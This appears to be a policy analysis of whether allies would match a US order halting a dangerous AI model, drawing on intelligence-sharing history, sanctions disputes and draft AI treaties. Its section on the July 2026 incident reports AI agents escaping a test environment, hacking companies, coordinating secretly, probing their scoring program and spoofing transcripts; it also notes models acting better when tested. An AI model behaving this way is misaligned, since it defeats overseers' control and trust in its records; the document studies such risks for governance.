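The American warnings about Ukraine were accurate but did not convince every ally. From November 2021, US officials told NATO governments that Russia was preparing a large invasion. Commercial satellite photographs showed the troops, but French and German officials mostly doubted that President Putin would use them, partly because an invasion looked so damaging for Russia and partly because they remembered that US intelligence about Iraq's weapons had been wrong. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was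 in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

| Case | Evidence shared | Recipients | Possible checks | Time to action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq, 2003 | Intercepted calls, satellite photographs, defectors' accounts | UN Security Council, with more for close allies | UN inspections in Iraq | 43 days from Powell's speech to the invasion |
| Salisbury, 2018 | Identity of the poison, intelligence on Russia's record | EU and NATO governments | OPCW laboratory tests | 22 days from the attack to coordinated expulsions |
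| Ukraine, 2021–22 | Troop movements, intelligence on Russian plans | NATO governments, Ukraine, later the public | Satellite photographs for the troops, but nothing similar for Putin's intentions | About three months from the first briefings to major sanctions |

The quality of the evidence explains only part of how allies responded. Expelling a few diplomats requires little sacrifice, whereas joining a war or cutting off Russian trade requires much more. Allies were also responding to an attack that had already happened in Salisbury, and they adopted their main sanctions on Russia only after it invaded Ukraine. An order to halt an unfinished model would be expensive for the host state and would rest on a prediction, so it looks more like the Ukraine warnings than the Salisbury case.

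### What an ally can check about a model

The US government could offer four kinds of evidence about a dangerous AI system: evaluation results, logs of what the system did, incident reports and live demonstrations. An ally could check at least part of each without receiving the model's weights.

| Evidence | How an ally could check it | What the owner could keep secret | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
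| Evaluation results | Run its own tests on the model over a secure connection | Weights and training methods | Need for the developer's cooperation |
| Logs | Send investigators to read them on the company's premises | Full copies of the logs | Possible gaps or forgeries |
| Incident reports | Compare them with the victims' own records | Most internal company records | Victims' partial view of events |
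| Demonstrations | Set a new challenge and watch the result | The method | Dangers too serious to demonstrate |

Evaluation results are the easiest evidence for allies to reproduce. Britain's AI Security Institute can test a model with its own questions while the model stays on the developer's machines, as it did with Anthropic's models before their release. If the danger is help with biological weapons, the institute's own cleared scientists can write the questions, so the Americans don't have to share theirs. But a developer that defies a halt order probably won't let foreign officials test its model. A result suggesting that a model is safe is also weaker evidence than one suggesting that it is dangerous, because some models behave better when they detect that they are being tested.

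A demonstration can be more convincing, since the ally chooses the challenge. Suppose the United States claims that a model can break a certain kind of encryption. British officials could generate a new key pair and send Washington only the public key. If the Americans returned the private key, the British would know that the attack worked without learning how. The test requires an attack that is practical, even if only on a shortened key. If the weakness were purely theoretical, someone in Britain would have to see the mathematics.

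Officials could test a model's hacking ability in a similar way, on an isolated network built by the ally. They could not safely ask a model to help make a real pathogen, so they would have to rely on less direct tests and the judgement of biologists.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had escaped a closed testing environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. It then let two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigate at its premises for six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They focused on the week from 7 to 13 July.

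METR published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and 700 had joined the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. As The Decoder noted in July, OpenAI had reported that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark. METR's investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the program that scored them worked. An ally deciding whether this was ordinary cheating or something more worrying would need that kind of detail, and probably could not have got it from OpenAI's first announcement.

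The investigators also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. An ally that received only logs could therefore be misled even if the Americans sent them in good faith. Records kept by the victims would help, because the attacker does not normally control those records. Hugging Face has a large office in Paris, and French officials could probably have asked it for its own account of the break-in.

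OpenAI kept the right to redact METR's report. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond the omissions flagged in the text. This is a reasonable compromise to protect trade secrets, but a foreign government might want one of its own officials present. According to The Decoder, METR had called on companies in late July, a month before its report, to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations.

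The report came 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure. An ally that waited that long before stopping anything would act too slowly. A provisional pause of 56 days, the period Britain allows for its urgent sanctions, would leave ample time for such a report if investigators got access at the start.

### A secret weakness in encryption

Britain publicly accepted secret American evidence about AI in December 2026, one day after the Americans announced it. On 2 December the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, and two other agencies published a joint statement about advances in cryptography. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some systems in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography,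 which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the affected algorithms, and referred questions about the discoverer to the NSA. Two days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They are withholding their methods and exactly when they made the discoveries.

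The one-day gap is a little misleading, since nobody has said when the NSA first briefed Britain. It also isn't public whether British mathematicians checked the result themselves. But they could have, and mathematics is unusually good evidence between allies because a specialist can verify an attack on an encryption method without trusting the person who found it.

People who weren't told the details had much less evidence to go on. Soghoian (2026) wrote in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that, as he understood it, those who knew the details were sworn to secrecy and risked losing access to further information if they spoke. This caused some confusion, and outside experts told Geller that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026). Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare,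 probably helped by confirming that his company had received a briefing and calling the matter "a big deal" (YAC News, *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately*, 2026).

Allies that agreed about the evidence did not all act the same way. Britain kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems should move to better encryption by the end of 2030, though Whitehouse stressed that the deadlines were not optional. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, also kept its 2030 target. Claessens (2026) reports in *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie* that German officials did not rule out shorter deadlines and that the European Commission shared the American concerns. Better encryption protects the country that adopts it, so this request was far easier to accept than a request to close a profitable data centre.

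France's position also shows the value of publishing what is safe to publish. In the same week, Anthropic released separate papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the newer encryption standards. A group of outside cryptographers had seen the papers about two weeks early and published its own assessment. ANSSI largely agreed with the group that the attack in the papers would need more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, which makes it useless in practice. A government preparing a halt order could likewise show its evidence early to a few trusted foreign experts, so that they could vouch for it when the order is announced.

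In the hypothetical developer's case, Britain would probably see secret American evidence before France or Japan, because it alone of the three belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership with the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The British minister might then have to defend a matching order in court. British judges can hear secret evidence in closed session, with a security-cleared lawyer representing the excluded party's interests, so secrecy would not necessarily defeat the order. The minister would find it harder to persuade Parliament and the site's employees.

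### The network of AI institutes

Governments' AI testers already meet through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which governments founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. All four countries in the hypothetical case are members. Britain coordinates the network, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, and the members met in Seoul in 2026.

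The network has run at least three joint tests. Singapore, Japan and Britain led one on how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third, in July 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

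These exercises are useful preparation, because testers who use the same methods will argue less about a result. But they are meant to improve the science of testing, not to decide whether to shut down a particular model. Members intend to share the results of their domestic evaluations "as appropriate", according to the mission statement in ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, which leaves each free to withhold results. The network has no publicly known procedure for emergencies or for classified results. Sharing secrets among all ten members would be awkward anyway, since some don't exchange much intelligence with each other.

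Bilateral arrangements go further. The United States and Britain signed a memorandum in 2024 under which their AI safety institutes planned at least one joint test of a public model and considered exchanging staff, according to ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested a Claude model and OpenAI's o1 before their release. A British official who had worked on such tests could judge an American claim about the next model within days. But the memorandum doesn't oblige either government to act on the findings.

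### Whether an incident would settle the matter

Many people expect governments to cooperate once an AI system has done visible harm. Chatham House argues that durable international governance of AI may emerge only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse for states than coordinating. It also warns that states increasingly disagree about what counts as credible evidence, and that companies still own most technical evaluations of their models. The Salisbury case gives some support to the argument about crises, since a poisoning on British soil united allies who had been divided over Russia.

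The attack on Hugging Face was a real incident, and it changed minds. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had forced the company to pause training. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, and Axios counted the July incident among the disclosures behind the growing calls for government intervention. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch bill. But no government seems to have ordered a halt or asked an ally to match one. The damage was limited, and the company had already stopped the agents.

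A worse incident would probably produce faster action against the system that caused it, but it would not settle what to do about the next model. One official could accept every fact in METR's report and still think better testing environments would solve the problem, while another could read the same report as an early sign that people will lose control of more capable systems. They would disagree about a forecast, much as American and French officials agreed on the number of Russian troops but disagreed about what Putin would do with them.

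Experts disagree about this forecast too. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median respondent put the chance that an inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10%. Many gave far lower or higher figures. The events of 2026 may have changed their views, but an American government could not honestly present the risk as an established fact. It could argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe justifies a pause, but an ally could legitimately reach a different judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

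Allies could narrow the disagreement by deciding in advance which test results would justify a pause. They might agree, for example, to stop any training run whose model repeatedly copies itself out of a test environment or disables its monitoring. Testers from each country could check whether the model had done either, and officials would not have to agree on the wider forecast during the emergency. The agreement would be only as good as the tests, and a government with a valuable model in its country might want to renegotiate the criteria.

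## Why allies refuse to match each other's orders

An ally may refuse a halt order for reasons that better evidence would not remove. In 1982 Britain's Conservative government was about as hostile to the Soviet Union as President Reagan's, but it still ordered British companies to disobey an American embargo.

### The Siberian gas pipeline

The Soviet Union was building a 3,000-mile pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. European companies had contracts to supply the compressors, which needed a type of rotor patented by the American company General Electric. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, Reagan banned American companies from selling equipment for the pipeline. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American licences. He had some basis for this in contract, because American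 technology licences had long obliged foreign buyers to follow American rules on resale (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

European governments wanted Soviet gas so they could depend less on oil from OPEC, the cartel of oil exporters. They also wanted the export orders, which *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982) put at $10–15 billion for the whole Soviet pipeline programme.

On 2 August the British trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, forbade four companies to comply with the embargo. He used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which Parliament had passed after a dispute over American antitrust law. According to Hansard (1982), he did so because the companies had signed their contracts before the embargo and many jobs were at risk. One was in Clydebank, where unemployment was close to 20%. Cockfield also thought it unfair that the United States kept selling grain to the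 Soviet Union while expecting its allies to bear the cost of sanctions.

Dresser Industries, a Texas company, told its French subsidiary to stop work on 21 compressors, but the French industry ministry ordered the subsidiary to deliver them, under a 1959 law that let the government requisition a company's services. A freighter left Le Havre with the first three in August. The United States responded by banning Dresser France and the state-owned company Creusot-Loire from receiving any American goods. Within days, senior officials advised Reagan to soften the penalties, which from September covered only oil and gas equipment. Italian, British and German companies shipped their equipment too.

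A Dutch judge reached the same result in a private lawsuit. Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American group, had agreed to sell a French company ground-vibration sensors bound for the Soviet Union, but then refused to deliver them because of the embargo. In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), the judge ordered it to deliver. He held that Sensor was a Dutch company whoever owned it, and that Dutch law governed the sale. International law sometimes lets a state regulate conduct abroad that threatens its security or directly affects its territory, but he found that this sale did neither.

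A halt order might do better on that last point, because a model running in the Netherlands could attack hospitals in Ohio. A Dutch subsidiary that obeyed the order might then have a defence if its customers sued.

Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982, after less than five months, and Siberian gas reached Western Europe in 1984. The hypothetical developer could face the same conflict. Its Californian parent could obey a halt order by telling the French site to stop, and the French government could order the site to carry on. Britain still has the 1980 act, which covers foreign measures that regulate international trade. An export-control letter like the one Anthropic received would fit that description better than an order under the AI Kill Switch bill.

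### European companies leave Iran

In 2018 the European Union tried to shield its companies from American sanctions on Iran, with much less success. President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement on 8 May and announced that sanctions would return after 90 and 180 days. European governments thought Iran was keeping to the agreement and wanted to save it.

On 7 August the EU extended its blocking statute, a 1996 regulation, to the restored American sanctions on Iran, according to Steptoe's *Cos. caught between Iran sanctions and EU blocking statute* (2018). The statute forbids European companies to comply with the listed American laws. It also lets them recover damages and nullifies foreign judgments based on those laws within the EU (European Parliament, 2018). A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply if not complying would seriously harm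 it.

Large companies, including Total, Maersk, Siemens and Peugeot, left Iran anyway. Total, which had signed a contract to develop a huge Iranian gas field, said in May 2018 that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing and that Americans held more than 30% of its shares. Clingendael's *European performance* argues that the United States could have had the same effect without claiming any power over conduct in Europe, because so many of these companies had American operations it could penalise.

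The blocking statute was also easy to avoid. *The renaissance of the blocking statute* points out that executives could wind down their Iranian business on an economic pretext. In 2021 the EU's highest court made this a little harder. It ruled that a company may end a contract with an Iranian customer without giving reasons, but must prove its motives if the evidence suggests it was obeying American sanctions. Tehran Bureau's *The EU's Iran-focused sanctions policy is dead in the water* reports that many people now dismiss the statute as a farce.

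The pipeline companies faced a direct order from their own government and, after September 1982, fairly narrow American penalties. Companies in Iran faced a general ban on complying with American sanctions, which European authorities rarely enforced, and they risked losing access to dollars. An AI developer with its headquarters, banks and main customers in the United States is even more exposed to American penalties than Total was. A French government that disliked a halt order would therefore need to do more than make compliance illegal. It might have to requisition the site, or find engineers willing to run it without headquarters.

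### Huawei and 5G

Even the countries that share the most intelligence disagreed about Huawei's telecoms equipment. The United States argued that China could use Huawei equipment in 5G mobile networks to spy on its allies or disrupt their communications. Australia had reached a similar conclusion in August 2018. Britain had not reached that conclusion, although it saw much of the same intelligence and had examined Huawei's equipment in a dedicated centre since 2010. The centre found poor engineering but no evidence of interference by the Chinese state.

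American officials threatened to share less intelligence with allies that used Huawei. In January 2020 Britain nevertheless decided to let Huawei supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its networks. Four months later the United States barred chipmakers that used American technology from supplying Huawei with chips it had designed. British experts concluded that they could no longer vouch for equipment built with substitute chips, and in July the government announced a ban on buying new Huawei equipment, starting at the end of the year.

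| Country | Decision on Huawei in 5G | Deadline for removing existing equipment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | August 2018 | – |
| Britain | July 2020 | End of 2027 |
| France | July 2020, by limiting permits to 3–8 years | About 2028 |
| Sweden | October 2020 | January 2025 |
| Canada | May 2022 | June 2024 |
| Germany | July 2024 | End of 2026 for core networks, end of 2029 for some other systems |

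The American supply rule led Britain to ban Huawei from its 5G networks within two months, after two years of argument had failed to. But Britain gave its operators more than seven years to remove the equipment they had already installed, because ministers expected the ban to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two or three years. The United States has similar leverage over AI data centres, but an ally that treated a halt order this way would announce its support and leave its existing data centres running for years.

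### Europe and Japan on slowing down

European and Japanese leaders said a lot in the autumn of 2026 about how they might respond to an American halt. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged leading developers to improve their models more slowly. This was a request to companies, not a government order, but it tested how allies react when Americans say AI is moving too fast.

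Commission president Ursula von der Leyen supported him four days later. She argued that if the people building the technology think it is time to slow down, governments should think so too (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union address*). She promised talks with the companies but set no date. Members of the European Parliament gave her a mixed response. Sceptics pointed out that few leading developers are based in Europe (Euronews, 2026, *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU*).

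Germany had already rejected a pause because it would mean falling behind, Heine (2026) reported in *L'Europe entre dans le débat sur la sécurité de l'IA*. The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, thought those leading in AI wanted everyone else to slow down so that they could keep their lead. "I can clearly see their self-interest," he told Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026) in *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*. The French developer Mistral made much the same accusation. On 3 December, President Macron called for faster investment to keep up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026).

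Japan has been more cautious than hostile. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for closer cooperation on AI safety at an international meeting in France in November but did not sign the closing document (Ziegler 2026, *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*). The same month, her government began discussing how to ease regulations that hold back the use of AI, with recommendations expected around May 2027 (News On Japan, *Japan Discusses Regulatory Reforms to Promote AI*).

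These statements suggest that France and Germany would be reluctant to match an order even if the Commission supported it. Their reluctance matters because the power to close a data centre mostly belongs to national governments. The statements are weaker evidence of how the two countries would act in an emergency, since nobody was telling these politicians that a particular model was about to cause harm.

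### Suspicion and lost investment

Lescure's suspicion would be hard to dismiss if the United States stopped foreign sites while American companies kept working. The June 2026 order had this defect because it exempted Americans. An order that first shut down the developer's American machines would be much harder to explain as protectionism, since the United States would lose the most. The hypothetical developer does 40% of its computing in the United States, twice as much as in any ally.

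Even then, a French minister might suspect that Washington was helping the developer's American rivals. The answer is to apply the same test to every company and let outsiders check the result. Some critics of a slowdown might accept this. In September, Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, rejected a slowdown but supported putting independent evaluators inside AI companies.

President Trump's opposition to slowing AI could make an American order to halt development more convincing. In September he said he would not allow the destruction of the AI industry, according to Japan Today's *Trump says he will not tolerate attempts to slow AI growth*. If his government still shut down one of its own companies' best projects, allies would have reason to think it had seen something alarming.

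Allies would also worry about economic losses. On 14 September, after the American calls to slow down, shares in the Japanese technology investor SoftBank fell 13.2% and those of the memory-chip maker Kioxia fell 9.8%, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *SoftBank and Kioxia Drop on US AI Warnings* (2026). An actual halt could do more damage, and a host state might lose services its companies use every day.

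The direct cost of a short pause is modest, though. If a data centre contains $4 billion of chips that last five years, leaving it idle for 56 days would cost the owner about $120 million in lost chip life. The United States could easily pay that. Compensation would be less likely to persuade the host state to accept a long halt, because it would fear losing the industry as well as the rent.

Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, proposes that the United States guarantee Europe access to American AI technology. Such a guarantee could help with a halt if it covered the models that remained in service. But the EU's most senior digital official asked for such guarantees in Washington and did not get any.

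### Risk, contracts and the advantage of carrying on

Britain and Australia disagreed about Huawei despite years of sharing intelligence, so allies with only a few days to consider an AI model could easily disagree too. A short provisional pause would give them more time to settle the question, though a sceptical minister could reasonably object that the United States might ask for another pause next month, and another after that.

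If an ally closed a developer's site, the developer would probably claim compensation, and the site's landlord and customers might sue too. Governments have a good defence when they act in good faith to protect the public and treat companies equally. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected the tobacco company Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay over the country's cigarette packaging rules. But the tribunal relied partly on an international treaty and on evidence from the World Health Organization, and a government that closed a data centre would have no similar treaty or evidence to cite.

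Allies may also exempt existing contracts. In January 1982 the German economics minister said that Germany's promise not to undermine the American sanctions applied only to new contracts. A government that applied the same rule to AI might ban new training runs but let current ones finish.

A host state may also gain by not joining a halt that others enforce. The pipeline embargo kept the American company Caterpillar from selling pipe-laying machines to the Soviet Union, but Japan let Komatsu complete a sale of similar ones. Likewise, France could end up with the only working copy of a very valuable model if it let the hypothetical developer continue.

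The best counterargument is that other developers depend on American progress. In *America First*, the newsletter mtslive suggests that Chinese companies improve their models partly by training on the output of American ones, so a slowdown in public American models might slow everyone. The author calls this speculation, and nobody has measured the effect well. The argument also applies only to rivals behind the frontier, not to a French site that already has the frontier model's weights and the chips to keep training them.

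### The chance that every ally acts

Even willing allies may not all act. Suppose a halt requires five host states to act, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five act is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%. To raise that to 90%, each state would need about a 98% chance of acting.

In reality the decisions would be linked, because all five governments would see much the same American evidence. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the evidence is convincing, and each ally has a 99% chance of acting if it is and a 54% chance if it isn't. Each ally still acts 90% of the time overall, but the chance that all five act rises to 77%.

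The opposite can happen if each ally would rather be the only one that refuses. In the extreme case, no two ever refuse at the same time, so their five 10% chances of refusing add up to 50%, and all five act only half the time.

| Assumption | Chance that all the necessary hosts act |
| --- | --- |
| Five hosts at 90%, independent | 59% |
| Five hosts at 90%, same evidence as above | 77% |
| Five hosts at 90%, always the same decision | 90% |
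| Five hosts at 90%, never two refusals together | 50% |
| Four hosts at 90% and one at 50%, independent | 33% |
| Five hosts at 70%, independent | 17% |
| Only three large hosts necessary, at 90%, independent | 73% |

The last row applies if two of the five hosts have very little computing power, say 1% of the developer's total each. If both refused, only 2% of the work would continue, unless the developer could send them more chips. But if the model is already finished, those two hosts matter as much as the others.

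If the five hosts together have 60% of the computing power and each refuses 10% of the time, an average of 6% of the work continues however their decisions are linked, provided nobody moves work between countries. That much leakage might be acceptable for a training run. A government that fears a single surviving copy should pay more attention to the chance that all five act, which depends more on how the decisions are linked.

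The 90% figure is generous, because Britain, France, Italy and West Germany refused to follow the pipeline embargo, and Japan has no clear power to issue a matching order. A visible disaster would raise the figure and link the allies' decisions more closely.

### What has changed allies' minds

Consultation has worked fairly well to reduce suspicion. Months of talks before Russia invaded Ukraine helped allies act together within days of the invasion. In 1982, by contrast, Reagan announced the wider embargo first and argued with his allies afterwards. When he lifted it, he said the allies had agreed to work out a common policy on trade with the Soviet Union, but France denied being part of any such deal.

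But consultation can also produce an agreement that leaves out the difficult part. According to Reiners, France dropped its objection to the EU joining Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, only after informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American controls on chip exports. When the United States proposed a broader pact in November, EU countries worried that it would limit their freedom to regulate, as Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports.

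Reciprocity has also worked reasonably well. South Korea adopted export controls on Russia soon after the United States offered exemptions to countries that did so. American grain sales to the Soviet Union had the opposite effect in 1982, because they made it easy for Cockfield to argue that the burden was unequal. Allies could not make that argument about a halt that stopped American machines first.

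Threats of economic loss have worked better than offers of compensation. Companies left Iran because they feared losing American business, and Britain reversed its position on Huawei after an American rule cut off the company's chips. The United States offered Europe coal in place of Soviet gas, but the gas pipeline went ahead. Compensation might still be enough for a 56-day pause, which costs far less than giving up a major source of energy.

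None of these methods has reliably persuaded a government that thought the danger was exaggerated and expected to profit by carrying on. The Netherlands came closest when it eventually restricted ASML's sales to China. The restrictions came at some cost to ASML, the country's most valuable company, but ASML could still sell its best machines elsewhere.

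## Mutual enforcement clauses in proposed AI treaties

A treaty could specify in advance what an ally must do when another country orders a halt. No such treaty exists, but researchers have drafted several. Their drafts contain detailed rules on how much computing power a developer may use, but hardly any on how quickly one country must enforce another's order.

### A standing ban instead of a halt order

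Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a 15-article treaty to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders expect such AI to kill everyone if built with current methods. The United States and China would run the treaty, and most other countries would join.

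The main rule limits the computing used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Members would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and monitor any run above 10<sup>22</sup>. Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit by mid-2025. The hypothetical company's new model would therefore be illegal in all four countries from the day the treaty took effect, and nobody would need to issue a halt order against it. Members would also presume that unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Allies would not have to agree that a particular model is dangerous, but they would ban a lot of training that is probably harmless.

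In Wales, the British government would have to enforce the ban under British law. It would do so through a matching order it had promised beforehand, but Parliament would still have to pass an act to make the order binding on the company.

Article I adds that each member "assists, or does not impede" reasonable measures by other members against development in countries that have not joined. It would therefore not oblige Britain to help the United States close a site in Wales or France. The word "or" also lets a member do nothing. But members could not obstruct these measures in the way that Britain and France obstructed the American pipeline embargo in 1982.

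| Measure in the MIRI draft | Who would act in Britain | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | British authorities | None |
| Approval of smaller monitored runs | American and Chinese inspectors at the site | Before training starts |
| Pause of a monitored run | British authorities, on an order from the treaty's technical body | None |
| Inspection of a suspected site | British authorities, by admitting inspectors | 24 hours after the United States and China agree |
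| Reply to another member's complaint | British government | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to explain |
| Sabotage, seizure or military action | Any member | None |

An American halt order would have no legal force of its own under this treaty. The closest equivalent would be an American inspector's refusal to approve a run. A monitored run could start only with written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, so an American official could prevent a run in Wales without any British decision. The inspector could not end a run once it had started. The technical body could order a pause if it saw worrying behaviour, but either the United States or China could veto that order, and Britain, France and Japan would have no vote.

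The 24-hour limit on inspections is short by diplomatic standards but leaves enough time for a large training run. A site with 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, could reach the upper training limit in under three hours and complete a run more than eight times that size in 24 hours. To address this, Scher and colleagues would put every cluster of more than 16 H100s under continuous monitoring, so that inspectors would need the 24-hour procedure mainly for hidden sites.

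If France let its site keep training, the United States could complain and would get an explanation within five days. If it was not satisfied, it could ask the treaty's Executive Council to find a violation, to demand that France give up the chips and to call for sanctions. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and both would have to agree, so China could block American enforcement against an American ally. The council would also have no deadline for deciding.

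Article XII would let any member act alone on "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence. It could impose sanctions, launch cyberattacks or carry out military strikes. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the council would review the action afterwards. In theory, this is the fastest way for other members to intervene in Wales. But it is hard to imagine the United States attacking a British data centre, and many lawyers would dispute that a training run justifies force in self-defence. Among allies, the practical threat would be sanctions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the procedures for disputes and withdrawal as ways to avert military conflict.

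Two other provisions would help with a company that operates in several countries. The first would bar members from hosting, funding or supervising banned research anywhere. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third. The second would require each member to penalise such research. If every member made it a serious crime, prosecutors would no longer face the dual criminality problem that kept Ian Norris from being extradited for price-fixing. However, this duty covers research into better training methods, and the draft leaves penalties for the training runs themselves to each country.

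This treaty would mostly allow finished models to keep running, and it would provide no clear basis for an order like the one against Anthropic in June 2026. The exception would be if inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, in which case the owner would have to switch them off.

### Evaluations, shared switches and middle powers

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a halt would depend on test results. A computing threshold would be used only to select models for testing. AI safety institutes would examine those models at intervals during training. If they found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make sure that development paused.

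This fits a halt order better than a fixed limit does, because it responds to evidence about one unfinished model. But Scholefield and colleagues don't say whether the American institute's finding would bind Britain if the British institute disagreed, and they set no deadline. In their abstract they give the institutes authority to pause development, but in their recommendations they leave enforcement to the states, so a British minister would still have to order the shutdown.

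How quickly such a treaty could be enforced would depend heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal under which developers must show that a model is safe. A host state could then stop a run as soon as the developer failed to produce the evidence. The researcher Luca Righetti suggests tests that would convince policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a randomised trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Such a trial would be very persuasive but could take months. Britain's institute has said that current tests can't certify a model as safe, so a strict burden on developers might amount to a ban.

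Governments could also build enforcement into the chips. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several governments keep approving them. With a similar system among allies, an American order could stop machines in Wales within minutes. A related idea is to put most of the world's advanced chips in a few jointly supervised sites, where an international body and each member could shut them off.

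Chip controls that could resist a capable government aren't ready, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that they will take two to five years to develop. A government that could switch off an ally's chips would also be tempted to do so in a trade dispute. After the June order, a French government would probably want a guarantee that Washington could not turn off the AI in French hospitals.

Some researchers want middle powers to form an AI agreement without waiting for the United States or China. It would take effect once members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and population. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada and South Korea would easily meet the economic threshold but have only about 9% of the world's people, so they would need a country like India. Members would agree beforehand on red lines and the penalties for crossing each one, from export controls to complete economic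 isolation. They would impose the penalties together, making it harder for the target to retaliate against any one of them.

Under that design, allies would press the United States to stop, which reverses the usual problem. An American halt order could still benefit, because the allies would already have decided how to respond to a company that broke the rules. The design would be weak against a member that hosted the company, unless the other members were ready to sanction an ally.

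Access to trade could also give states a reason to comply. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others in which an international organisation certifies countries that enforce its AI standards, and certified countries restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Scholefield and colleagues also cite research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. South Korea quickly adopted controls on Russia after the United States offered exemptions, which also suggests that trade incentives can encourage compliance.

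### Whether a partial coalition is enough

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt alone might delay superintelligence by only about six months, until a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese halt might delay it by a couple of years, until someone else caught up. MIRI nevertheless rejects the objection that a treaty is useless unless every country joins.

MIRI's case rests on the supply of chips. It points out that American companies design most AI chips and that TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced processors in a couple of plants. TSMC depends on ASML's machines, and three companies dominate the market for the memory the chips need. A coalition that included these countries could refuse to supply outsiders and could check that nobody outside was renting its cloud computers. The outsiders' existing chips would gradually wear out or become obsolete. Members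 would also ban imports of outsiders' AI services and offer countries that joined access to supervised computing.

The sanctions on Russia give this argument some support. Russia found substitutes for sanctioned goods largely because China did not join the sanctions. An AI coalition that included China would leave outsiders with no comparable supplier. If China stayed out, countries could probably evade the coalition's restrictions much as Russia did, though Chinese companies still struggle to make the most advanced chips.

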